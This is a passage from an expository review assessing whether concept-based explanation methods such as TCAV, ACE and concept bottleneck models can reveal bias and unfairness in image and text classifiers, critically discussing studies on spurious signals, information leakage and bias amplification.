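| Women | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 51.8% |

For the two first languages, the signs of the scores match the gaps. But at the second layer the network looks as sensitive to being a woman as to speaking Gujarati, even though there is no gap for women and the gap for Gujarati speakers is almost half a mark. The classifier for women was barely more accurate than guessing, so its vector may have little to do with sex. The cosine also doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, so it doesn't show how many marks a speaker would gain or lose.

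The gaps in the table come from human examiners' marks, and they don't measure unfairness either, since Dutch speakers may have spoken better English. The network would be unfair if it marked Dutch speakers higher than the examiners did, but Labroo and colleagues don't report its errors by group. They acknowledge that sensitivity to a concept isn't necessarily unfair when the concept correlates with ability.

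In the network that processes the recordings, by contrast, a classifier at one layer could identify a speaker's sex with 85.0% accuracy and Dutch speakers with 88.5%, but the cosines were only −0.02 and 0.04. As with the chest X-rays, the network encoded the attributes far more strongly than its output responded to them.

A 2021 study by Wei and colleagues, which Labroo and colleagues built on, offers better support for concept scores. Wei and colleagues deliberately gave a simpler marking system a bias based on speakers' first language, and the concept vectors revealed the bias. Strong biases that the vectors showed in the training data also matched biases in new tests that experts had marked. Auditors need this kind of check, though it is easier to pass when the bias is strong.

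### Which unfairness?

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, compared a concept score with several fairness measures. They tested whether each of three language models linked topics such as "food" more closely with "positive" or with "negative". To compute the score, they translated the vectors into features that are easier to interpret, then took the difference between the topic's cosine similarity to "positive" and its cosine similarity to "negative".

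They then had the models judge whether real reviews were positive, and compared reviews that mentioned a topic with reviews that didn't. The table gives the rank correlation between the concept score and three kinds of gap across six topics. F1 measures accuracy by combining precision with the true positive rate. The last column covers differences in the overall pattern of predictions, much as demographic parity does.

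| Model | Gap in F1 | Gap in equal opportunity | Gap in overall predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | 1.00 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise the high correlations and call the agreement with existing measures strong. That is fair for the first column, although six topics are very few and the "groups" are reviews, not people. In the second column, the score was nearly useless for one model and almost exactly backwards for another.

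That is not entirely due to the concept score. In Llama, the gap in equal opportunity and the gap in overall predictions had a rank correlation of −0.94, so a score that matched one perfectly would correlate strongly and negatively with the other.

Studies of other kinds of explanation have found similarly weak links to measured unfairness. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), differences in error rates between groups accounted for only about 6% of the variance in how much the explanations differed between those groups. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested explanations that score individual words in hate-speech classifiers. The average weight on words that name a group helped rank models by how much their predictions changed when another group's name replaced the original. The other explanation-based measures did no better than chance, and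 no explanation method reliably identified the fairest model.

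## Can people find a bias they did not suspect?

TCAV scores only the concepts that someone thinks to test, such as "female". Sex, race and age are easy to think of because the law names them, but proxies are harder to anticipate. Suppose a hiring model scores recorded video interviews and marks applicants down when the picture is blurry. If people in one ethnic group tend to own cheaper webcams, blur is a proxy for ethnicity. An auditor who tests only for sex, age and ethnicity would not learn from the scores that webcam quality matters. The ethnicity score could pick up the effect of blur, but only if the probe set's pictures of that group were also blurry.

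If the company has recorded ethnicity, comparing selection rates by ethnicity would expose the disparity even if no one suspected the webcams. But the company still wouldn't know what to fix. Testing more concepts has limited value, because the possible concepts are endless and people seldom want more than about 32 in an explanation. ICON's unexplained share can indicate that the list is incomplete, but not which concepts are missing.

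### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people discover that a network relies on such a signal. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. Been Kim, TCAV's lead author, was one of the four researchers.

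The researchers trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. For example, every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class might carry the tag.

To confirm that a network had learned the signal, Adebayo and colleagues added the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, then ran the network again. The spurious score is the share of these pictures that the network then assigned to the class linked with the signal. For example, if the network changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 X-rays after the tag is added, the score is 0.9. They called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below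 0.1 for all three signals in every class. This test needs no explanation method, but it requires knowing the signal in advance.

They then used three measures of how reliable an explanation is:

- Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) measures whether the explanation of a spurious network points to the signal in pictures that contain it.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares spurious and normal networks on pictures without the signal. If their explanations look alike, nothing warns the user.
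- The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two kinds of network on pictures with the signal. If their explanations look alike, a user may suspect a normal network.

For the hand X-rays, the ordinary TCAV concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues used 325 images per concept and trained each CAV 100 times. They compared the resulting scores at the 5% significance level using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution.

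When they tested the signal itself as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only the medical concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks for any of the three signals. A network could move more than 85% of other X-rays into one class because of a tag while its scores for wrists and finger joints looked ordinary. This isn't very surprising, because a network that relies on a tag when there is one may still use the bones when there isn't. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the scores were identical, but it would have given an auditor little reason to suspect a problem.

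Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than saliency maps, but the evidence for this is harder to follow. Their table shows no significant difference between normal and spurious networks on the false alarm measure, which by their definition would suggest that false alarms are likely.

This problem was clearer with saliency maps. On hand X-rays with a tag, the spurious networks' maps highlighted the tag, and their similarity to the correct map was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. For the blur, even the spurious networks' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

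### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues next asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups that there might be spurious signals. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw saliency maps, TCAV scores or the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

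| Explanation | Spurious model, no hint | Spurious model, hint | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the spurious model, and only when given the hint. Adebayo and colleagues report this success only for visible signals.

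Even without the hint, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and these differences were statistically significant. But the people who saw influential training pictures also gave the normal model a 3, so they may simply have become more cautious.

The same doubt applies to TCAV's success. The hint lowered the median rating by one point for both the spurious model and the normal model, so the gap between them stayed the same. These results are at least as consistent with the hint making people more suspicious in general as with it helping them tell the two models apart, although medians on a five-point scale are crude and could hide a real improvement.

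In a fairness audit, sex and race are like a known signal and an unforeseen proxy is like an unknown one. The blur result is also discouraging because many proxies in photographs, such as lighting, picture quality or camera make, have no outline to point to.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information about spurious signals than this suggests. They objected that the three reliability measures are hard to interpret and use different units for different kinds of explanation. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection and 0.996 for cause for concern, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and 0.991. Because these two measures gave noise and perfect explanations nearly the same scores, they are not much use, at least on simple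 images like those in the test.

Their alternative uses a classifier instead of a human reader. For each signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they used computer-drawn shapes to train 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier to recognise which kind of network an explanation came from, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The classifier's accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

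Across two data sets and three signals, the scores were 0.72 to 1.00 for heatmaps, 0.68 to 0.89 for influential training examples and 0.57 to 0.74 for concepts. Concepts came last in five of the six tests. The concept method used a network's activations to predict which of a list of concepts a picture contains, so it was different from TCAV. As expected, it did best on pictures that contained the signal. Unexpectedly, it also scored slightly above 0.5 on pictures without the signal from classes unrelated to it.

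On one data set, the classifier identified spurious networks almost perfectly from heatmaps in which a person would see nothing wrong. The two studies don't really conflict, because Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people notice a problem, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain any evidence of it.

The reply is weaker when nobody suspects the signal, because the classifier learned from 70 networks that the researchers had deliberately trained to rely on the signal it was meant to detect. An auditor could do the same by training hiring models that penalise women and learning to recognise their explanations, but would have to think of the bias first. The auditor would also need the company's training procedure and enough computing power to train dozens of models.

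### Searching for concepts automatically

A more direct solution is to have a program propose the concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* introduced a method called ACE for this purpose, on the grounds that people may fail to choose the right concepts to test. It works in three steps:

1. Take pictures from one class, 50 in the original experiments, and cut each into segments at three levels of detail. Small segments tend to capture textures, and larger ones capture parts or whole objects.
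2. Run every segment through the network, group segments with similar activations and discard those that fit no group well. Each remaining group is a concept.
3. Use the segments in each group as a probe set and calculate a TCAV score.

For basketball pictures, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers checked 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. When they stitched pieces of jersey onto a blank image, the network classified the result as basketball, which is good evidence that it used the jerseys. Nobody had to suspect jerseys beforehand, a clear advantage over ordinary TCAV.

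But ACE can only find things that its first step, segmentation, cuts out. When Adebayo and colleagues tested this step with their own signals, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. It would probably have similar trouble with sex or age, because a face might end up in one segment, but neither sex nor age is a separate part of the picture.

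Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the network's mistakes to decide which of the discovered concepts are suspicious. Their method needs pictures with correct class labels, but no labels for sex or any other possible source of bias. For each class, they cut small patches from pictures the network assigned to that class and collect the patches' activations in a table A, with one row per patch. They then approximate the table as

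A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and U gives the amount of each concept in each patch. No number in U or W may be negative, so the method has to build each patch by adding concepts. The experiments with photographs used ten concepts per class.

They then take each picture that the network got wrong and move its activations a step in the direction that would correct the mistake:

a′ = a − d∇L

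Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and d sets the size of the step. The network's weights stay the same. The aim is to see which concepts the step switches on or off.

In Waterbirds, a standard test, a network must tell land birds from water birds, and 95% of the training birds appear against the matching background. If the network misses a land bird because the bird is in front of the sea, the correcting step should switch "forest" on. If it mistakes a duck in a forest for a land bird, the step should switch "forest" off. Features of the birds themselves should change less consistently. The bias score is the average of the rise in the first case and the fall in the second. Suppose "forest" is active for 20% of the missed land birds before the step and 90% after it, a rise of 0.7, and that for water birds mistaken for land birds it goes from 80% to 20%, a fall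 of 0.6. The score is then 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues use.

On Waterbirds, the method reliably found the backgrounds. When the researchers removed the flagged concepts from the activations, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts lowered it to 43.7%. This difference is convincing evidence that the method flagged the right concepts.

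The result was less clear for celebrity photographs, where a network sorted blond from non-blond hair and sex was the spurious signal. The flagged concepts had an average correlation with sex of 0.163, compared with 0.124 for the other concepts, and no concept had a correlation above 0.4. The flagged concepts included hair, lips, eye make-up and the darkness of the background. Vitry and colleagues think patches are too small to capture sex as a single concept, because the evidence for it is spread over the whole face.

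Removing these concepts still raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 43.4% to 53.8%. Removing random concepts gave 45.4%, but with an uncertainty of 17.9 points either way, so the comparison doesn't show that the choice of concepts mattered. Methods that retrain a network using labels for each person's sex raise accuracy for this group above 80%, so an organisation that can record the groups has good reason to do so.

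In a test with coloured digits, the method never flagged a concept for the digit nine, which was grey. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the network treated grey as a default and barely encoded it. The method might likewise miss a bias in favour of whatever a network treats as the default, perhaps a white face or a standard accent.

The method also depends on the model's mistakes, so it can miss bias in the labels. If a hiring model perfectly reproduced the prejudiced decisions used as labels, there would be no mistakes to examine.

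### What is left for a person to judge

A program that proposes concepts produces groups of image fragments, and a person has to work out what the fragments in each group have in common. In a test of ACE with 30 participants, an average of 56% described a concept with the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". That level of agreement is enough to explain how a classifier tells zebras from cabs, but a fairness auditor needs to know whether a group of fragments means "person", "woman" or "young white woman".

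Vitry and colleagues used an image-labelling program to reduce the guesswork. For one concept flagged in the blond class, its suggestions included "human hair", "hair" and "body hair". The researchers looked at the patches and thought the concept might represent the hair's length or shape more than its colour. This matters because a classifier for blond hair should use colour, not length. Looking at more patches may not settle the question, since long hair and blond hair appear in the same ones. A better test is to edit the length of the hair and rerun the network, as Jung and colleagues did with a similar classifier.

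Someone must also decide whether using the concept is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues say that calling a signal spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject. Jerseys are a reasonable clue for sorting sports photographs but a bad one for finding every picture of children playing basketball in a park. A hiring model that responds to gaps in employment requires the same kind of judgment, because gaps may indicate out-of-date skills in some jobs but may also count against people who took time off to raise children.

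### How explanations change fairness judgments

Even when an explanation names the protected attribute, people may disagree about whether the model is unfair. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied this with 160 online workers and a simple model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model used age, race, the seriousness of the charge and past convictions. One version learned from the original records, and another from records that the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. Each participant rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7 and saw one of four kinds of explanation:

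- Influence: how strongly each feature counts for or against reoffending.
- Demographic: what share of people in each category, such as an age group, reoffended or didn't.
- Sensitivity: which single change to this defendant's record, including race, would reverse the prediction.
- Case-based: what happened with identical or similar defendants.

Two of the explanation types concern a particular defendant. One of these, the sensitivity explanation, shows whether changing an attribute of the defendant would change the prediction. Participants rated the model trained on the original records as less fair, and they gave lower fairness ratings to predictions that a change of race would reverse than to other predictions. The gap between these two kinds of prediction was larger when participants saw explanations about the particular defendant.

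The effect depended on what people already believed. About a third of the participants considered it fair or neutral to use race in such predictions, and they didn't rate the model trained on the original records as less fair than the other model. People who trusted machine learning gave higher fairness ratings when they saw general explanations of the model. Case-based explanations tended to get the lowest ratings. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, just over half of whom had reoffended.

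The study by Dodge and colleagues shows how people react when an explanation spells out a bias, but finding a bias without that help is harder. Only 23 predictions, about 2% of the cases in their test data, would be reversed by a change of race, and the researchers made sure that each participant saw two of them. Someone who looked at six randomly chosen cases would have about a seven in eight chance of seeing no such prediction. An auditor would do better to flip the race in every record and count how many predictions change.

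In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 personnel managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without explanations and then with one of three kinds. The managers found the explained versions more helpful and trustworthy, but mostly didn't understand them better. Among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, "what if" explanations reduced the average number of correct answers to five factual questions from 2.93 to 2.36. Only managers with high self-rated knowledge who saw a list of important features improved significantly, from 1.98 to 3.35, and their score without explanations was unusually low. The questions were about what the dashboard showed, not whether the ranking was fair, but managers who misread a dashboard are unlikely to find a hidden bias in the ranking.

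Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole in three conditions: alone, with advice from an AI system, and with the same kind of advice plus a chart of the system's ethnic bias. The advice and charts were simulated. For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between the percentages of Black and white candidates denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap was smallest when participants saw the chart, and the gap between male and female candidates followed the same pattern.

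However, the participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart. One extra denial creates a gap of 25 percentage points when there are four candidates of each race, as in the decisions made alone, but a gap of only about six points when there are 16 of each, as with the chart. The last column of the table gives the average gap expected if people had tossed a coin for every decision.

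| Condition | Decisions | Racial gap in denials (points) | Gap between the sexes (points) | Gap from coin tosses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| With AI advice | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

The racial gaps are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. This suggests that the different numbers of decisions in each condition mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they wouldn't. People don't decide at random, however, and the charts may have had some effect. Testing this would require the same number of decisions in each condition.

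The charts didn't significantly change how often people followed the advice, and they made the system harder to use. Participants had watched a short video on reading the charts, but they correctly identified which group the bias worked against, if any, only 60% of the time.

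## Does a model that decides from named concepts treat groups more fairly?

TCAV and its successors examine a network after training. A concept bottleneck model is instead built to decide from named concepts. Its first stage turns an input into a list of concept scores, and its second stage makes the decision from those scores alone.

### Correcting a concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this design to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. The first stage scores ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs, and the second predicts the severity on a scale from 0 to 3. They compared three ways of training the stages:

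- Independent: the second stage learns from the signs that radiologists recorded.
- Sequential: the first stage learns the signs, and the second then learns from its scores.
- Joint: both stages learn together by minimising (error in the decision) + λ × (error in the concepts).

In joint training, a small λ lets the model distort the concepts if that improves its decisions.

A radiologist who sees that the model has scored a smudge as a bone spur can change that score and rerun the second stage. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the recorded values. Correcting two signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, corrections made the grades slightly less accurate, so accurate decisions don't guarantee that the scores mean what their names suggest.

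The design was about as accurate as an ordinary network. On the X-rays, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. It misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

The hope is that a hiring model limited to concepts such as "nursing licence" and "five years' experience" could not use a face or a first name. Another experiment by Koh and colleagues gives this some support. They pasted each species of bird onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Their explanation is that many species share a concept such as wing colour, so the model sees that concept against many backgrounds and is less likely to confuse it with a particular background. They add that the benefit depends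 on which concepts the designer chooses.

### What a score of 0.74 can hide

Leakage is information that passes through a model's concept scores but is not part of what the concepts mean. Suppose a model sorts photographs into doctors and nurses, and one of its concepts is "stethoscope". Most of the doctors in its training pictures were men, and the model's first stage, which scores the concepts, gives slightly higher stethoscope scores to men: 0.74 for a man wearing one and 0.71 for a woman wearing one. Anyone reading these scores would correctly conclude that both people have a stethoscope.

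If the second stage computes 100 × (score − 0.725) and converts the result to a probability, the man has an 82% chance of being labelled a doctor and the woman an 18% chance. A weight of 100 might look suspicious, but weights of 1 or −1 produce the same gap if 100 concepts each differ by 0.03 between the sexes, and no single weight would then stand out.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that concept scores can leak information useful for a decision even when the first stage is trained without reference to that decision. They trained the first stage to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using only pictures of other digits. The correct answer was always no, so the true concept values would have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second stage trained on the scores told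 them apart correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores reflected how much each picture looked like a 4 or a 5, which gave some information about which digit it was.

Joint training can leak more information. In another of their tests, the label depended equally on three unrelated yes-or-no properties, but the model had named concepts for only two. A network that received the true values of those two reached an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third property. If that property had been an applicant's sex, the model could have used it even though sex was not one of the named concepts.

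Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.74 and 0.71. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, hold that a bottleneck can't leak if it rounds its scores and its stages learn independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. (Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, credit them with finding that rounded scores leak more than unrounded ones, which reverses their result.)

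For fairness, the disagreement about leakage is partly about terminology. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow over a million combinations, and if the concepts include "necktie" and "blouse", some combinations will reveal a person's sex quite reliably. The concepts are then proxies for sex, even though there is no leakage, because each score measures only the concept it is named for.

### Bias amplification in pictures of everyday actions

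In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept bottleneck models reduce gender bias. They used 20,792 photographs from imSitu, a collection labelled by what people are doing, such as frying or pedalling. The photographs cover 200 actions and include nearly equal numbers of men and women overall, but in the average action about 62% of the people are of one sex.

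The language model GPT-3 proposed the concepts, and 1,976 remained after filtering, most of them objects or places, such as "kettle" and "beach". CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, scored how well each concept fitted each photograph, with no labelling by hand. Such scores are known to be imprecise. For example, *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) found that CLIP's score for "tail" rises for cats even in pictures that show only the face.

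The measure of fairness comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They train a classifier to guess a person's sex from the model's output for a photograph, without seeing the photograph. They then train another to guess it from the correct labels, after randomly changing enough of these to make them as inaccurate as the model. Then

bias amplification = accuracy of guessing from the model − accuracy of guessing from the altered labels

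A positive result means that the model's output is more closely tied to sex than its accuracy alone would explain. For an ordinary network on imSitu, Wang and colleagues got 76.9% − 56.5%, or about 20 points. When they balanced the data so that each action had as many men as women, the figure was still about 22. They suspect that unlabelled details in the images cause this. For example, if children often appear in cooking scenes, and across all scenes appear more often with women than with men, a network that associates children with cooking will predict "cooking" too often for women.

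Part of their 20 points may come from the method, because one classifier received the network's detailed raw scores and the other received only labels. Tong and colleagues describe using predicted labels instead of raw scores, which makes the comparison fairer and probably helps explain their smaller figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification (points) | Accuracy after debiasing | Bias amplification after debiasing (points) |
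|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.10% | 8.68 | 42.83% | 7.21 |
| Bottleneck with few non-zero weights | 41.51% | 8.19 | 40.06% | 6.87 |
| Bottleneck using only the strongest concepts | 43.35% | 7.84 | 42.69% | 6.29 |

The plain bottleneck in the second row lowered bias amplification by only half a point and accuracy by 2.6 points. Tong and colleagues averaged five runs but give no margins of error, so the half-point drop may be due to chance.

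The researchers blame leakage, and their results for one photograph of someone frying show why. The bottleneck classified it correctly using 332 concepts, and the largest contributions came from sensible ones such as "a stove". When they kept only the top 25, the prediction changed to "cooking". Each of the other 307 had little to do with frying, but their combined contribution was about as large as that of the top eight.

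The first remedy, in the third row, keeps the highest concept scores for each photograph and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't require a record of anyone's sex, and it improved fairness and accuracy compared with the plain bottleneck. But accuracy came close to the ordinary network's only with about 1,000 concepts per photograph, far more than anyone could read. With 30 concepts, accuracy was 37.5%.

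Adversarial debiasing helped more. During training, a second network learns to predict the person's sex from the model's output, while the model learns to label actions correctly and make that prediction harder. This method requires training data that records people's sex.

Tong and colleagues report that their best model reduced bias by 28%, from 8.68 to 6.29. Most of that reduction doesn't need a bottleneck, since debiasing the ordinary network lowers the figure to 7.21. The further drop to 6.29 is the clearest evidence for bottlenecks, because the two debiased models are almost equally accurate.

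The bias amplification result is not evidence that the model makes fewer mistakes about either women or men. The study doesn't report accuracy by sex, and bias amplification can miss serious unfairness. If managers hired 90% of male applicants and 10% of equally qualified female applicants, a model that copied their decisions perfectly would have a bias amplification of zero, because its decisions would reveal an applicant's sex exactly as well as the managers' decisions do.

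### Taking concepts out

A simple way to make a bottleneck fairer might be to delete the concepts that stand for sex. To find them, Tong and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict sex and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. Some were obvious proxies, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but others, such as "clay" and "a mat", were not. Another was "a nurse", which the model may need.

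Removing the most biased concepts and retraining the model did not improve its fairness. The researchers suspect that the model learned to get the same information from the remaining concepts. Setting the unwanted concepts' scores to zero at prediction time, without retraining, worked slightly better. It lowered bias amplification by 0.5 points when applied to the 50 most biased concepts and by 0.3 points when applied to 46 concepts picked out by a language model, but reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points.

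*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports more success from also changing the training data. The method uses the scores of the rejected concepts to find training pictures that go against the usual pattern, such as a water bird on grass, and gives them more weight. The rejected concepts then no longer predict the label, so the model gains little by recovering them from other scores. This raised accuracy for the worst-off group by up to 26%. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that deleting unwanted concepts can match methods that retrain, when combined with a second stage that groups related concepts. Both teams used standard tests with known spurious signals. A background such as "forest" is probably easier to name and remove than sex, whose signs are spread over the whole picture.

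Another option is to control which concepts can affect which. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) tests this on an invented casting decision based on photographs of celebrities, in which a manager considers attractive people more "qualified" and hires qualified people who have a pointy nose. The researchers measured how much changing "attractive" affected "should be hired" before and after they held "qualified" fixed. In a standard bottleneck with a linear second stage, the effect rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because every concept feeds directly into the decision. In their own model, "attractive" can act only through "qualified", and the effect fell to 0.0%.

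The design practically guarantees that zero. Attractiveness could still influence the decision, because the model computes the weights in its equations from the photograph itself. Changing the "attractive" score would not reveal that influence. Editing the photograph would be a better test.

### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model that can use nothing else will be inaccurate. He demonstrated this on a task with 200 bird species and only 22 concepts. A bottleneck trained to prevent leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model that could also use 500 unnamed numbers.

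He calls leakage benign if the unnamed information supplies whatever the input reveals about the label beyond the named concepts, and if each concept stays in its own place, so that correcting it works as expected. To encourage benign leakage, he penalised the model during training for errors that remained after he set every concept to its true value. The resulting model scored the concepts about as accurately as the strict one, and correcting them improved its predictions. The five concepts that mattered most for each species were also largely the same in both models.

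This is a convincing reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it is less reassuring about oversight. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may learn to encode information about the spread in its concept scores. This makes the recommendation more accurate, but a doctor can't check reasoning that the concepts don't show.

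When the label itself is unfair, the first condition works against fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical job-related concepts, and managers hired 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A model limited to those concepts must treat all 200 alike, so it matches the managers' decisions half the time. A model that can also detect sex can approve all the men, reject all the women and match 60% of the decisions. Sex is the information about the label that the photograph or CV adds to the concepts, so leakage must include it to count as benign. Under the second condition, that information remains even after every concept is corrected.

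Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may learn shortcuts that violate fairness, but sets the problem aside because ordinary networks have it too. They do, but people hoped a bottleneck would make models fairer by avoiding it. Tong and colleagues describe their approach as fairness through unawareness, which Hardt and colleagues had rejected because other features can act as proxies for a protected attribute. Leakage gives a model another way to recover that attribute.

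A strict bottleneck can also be unfair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* points out that the choice of concepts can put some groups at a disadvantage. If a hiring model's list includes "continuous employment" but not skills that people kept up while raising children, it will underrate some qualified applicants, most of them probably women. Leaked information about those skills would help these applicants. Adding the skills to the list would help them too, and would let an auditor see what the model was using.

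## What do these methods show about bias in language models?

An employer can paste a CV into a language model and ask for a "Yes" or "No" on whether to interview the person. The model breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next token. The logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" serves as a hiring score. Each layer produces a vector of activations for every token, so an auditor can look for a "female" direction in these activations, as in an image network. The auditor can also rewrite the CV, which is much easier than editing a photograph.

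### Directions for concepts in text

An early use of TCAV on text was to check classifiers that detect abusive comments. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) tested two classifiers trained on comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic. They averaged the concept examples to make each CAV, because CAVs trained against random tweets gave results they couldn't reproduce.

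Explicit anti-Asian abuse scored 0.92 and 0.96 in the two classifiers. Implicit abuse, such as blaming China for the virus without swearing, scored 0.00 in both with examples from one collection of tweets, and 0.19 and 0.32 with examples from another. The classifiers were also worse at detecting abuse in a collection where most of it was implicit (AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.64) than in one where most was explicit (0.73 and 0.74). The scores therefore reflected a real weakness, though the difference in performance was modest.

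A second study, *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022), examined a classifier whose developers had already trained it to treat comments about different groups more equally. The researchers made concepts from short sentences of the form "They are [adjective]". For the class "toxicity", very negative adjectives scored 0.87, while neutral and positive ones scored 0. When the sentences named a group instead of "they", neutral and sometimes even positive adjectives got high scores for some classes.

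A score of 0 in these studies does not mean that the concept has no effect. Random text also scored 0, rather than the 0.5 expected of a meaningless direction. This is probably because an average of activations partly represents ordinary text, and moving towards ordinary text lowers the toxicity logit for every input.

Finding a direction that works on new texts is harder. *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) compares CAVs, concept bottleneck models and bias subspaces as ways to detect gender, race, religion and disability in embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole text. A bias subspace needs no labelled texts because it is computed by averaging the embeddings of a few words for each group and subtracting the average across groups.

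CAVs for gender had an F1 score of 0.91 on professional biographies when trained on other biographies, but only 0.45 when trained on a different kind of text. For bottleneck models, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.11. A badly placed cut-off may explain some of this drop, since a direction can rank texts fairly well even when the cut-off is wrong.

The worst result for CAVs, 0.08, came from tweets labelled by whether the writer used African American English. The CAVs had been trained on texts that mention racial groups. A text about Black people differs from a text by a Black person, even though an auditor might call both concepts "race". CAVs and bottlenecks did best on groups common in the training data, whereas bias subspaces did better on marginalised groups. Schröder and colleagues found none of the methods convincing without further work.

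### Comparing a model's reasons with its answers

Rewriting the text avoids the search for a direction. It also makes it possible to check the reasons a model gives for its answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this in five steps:

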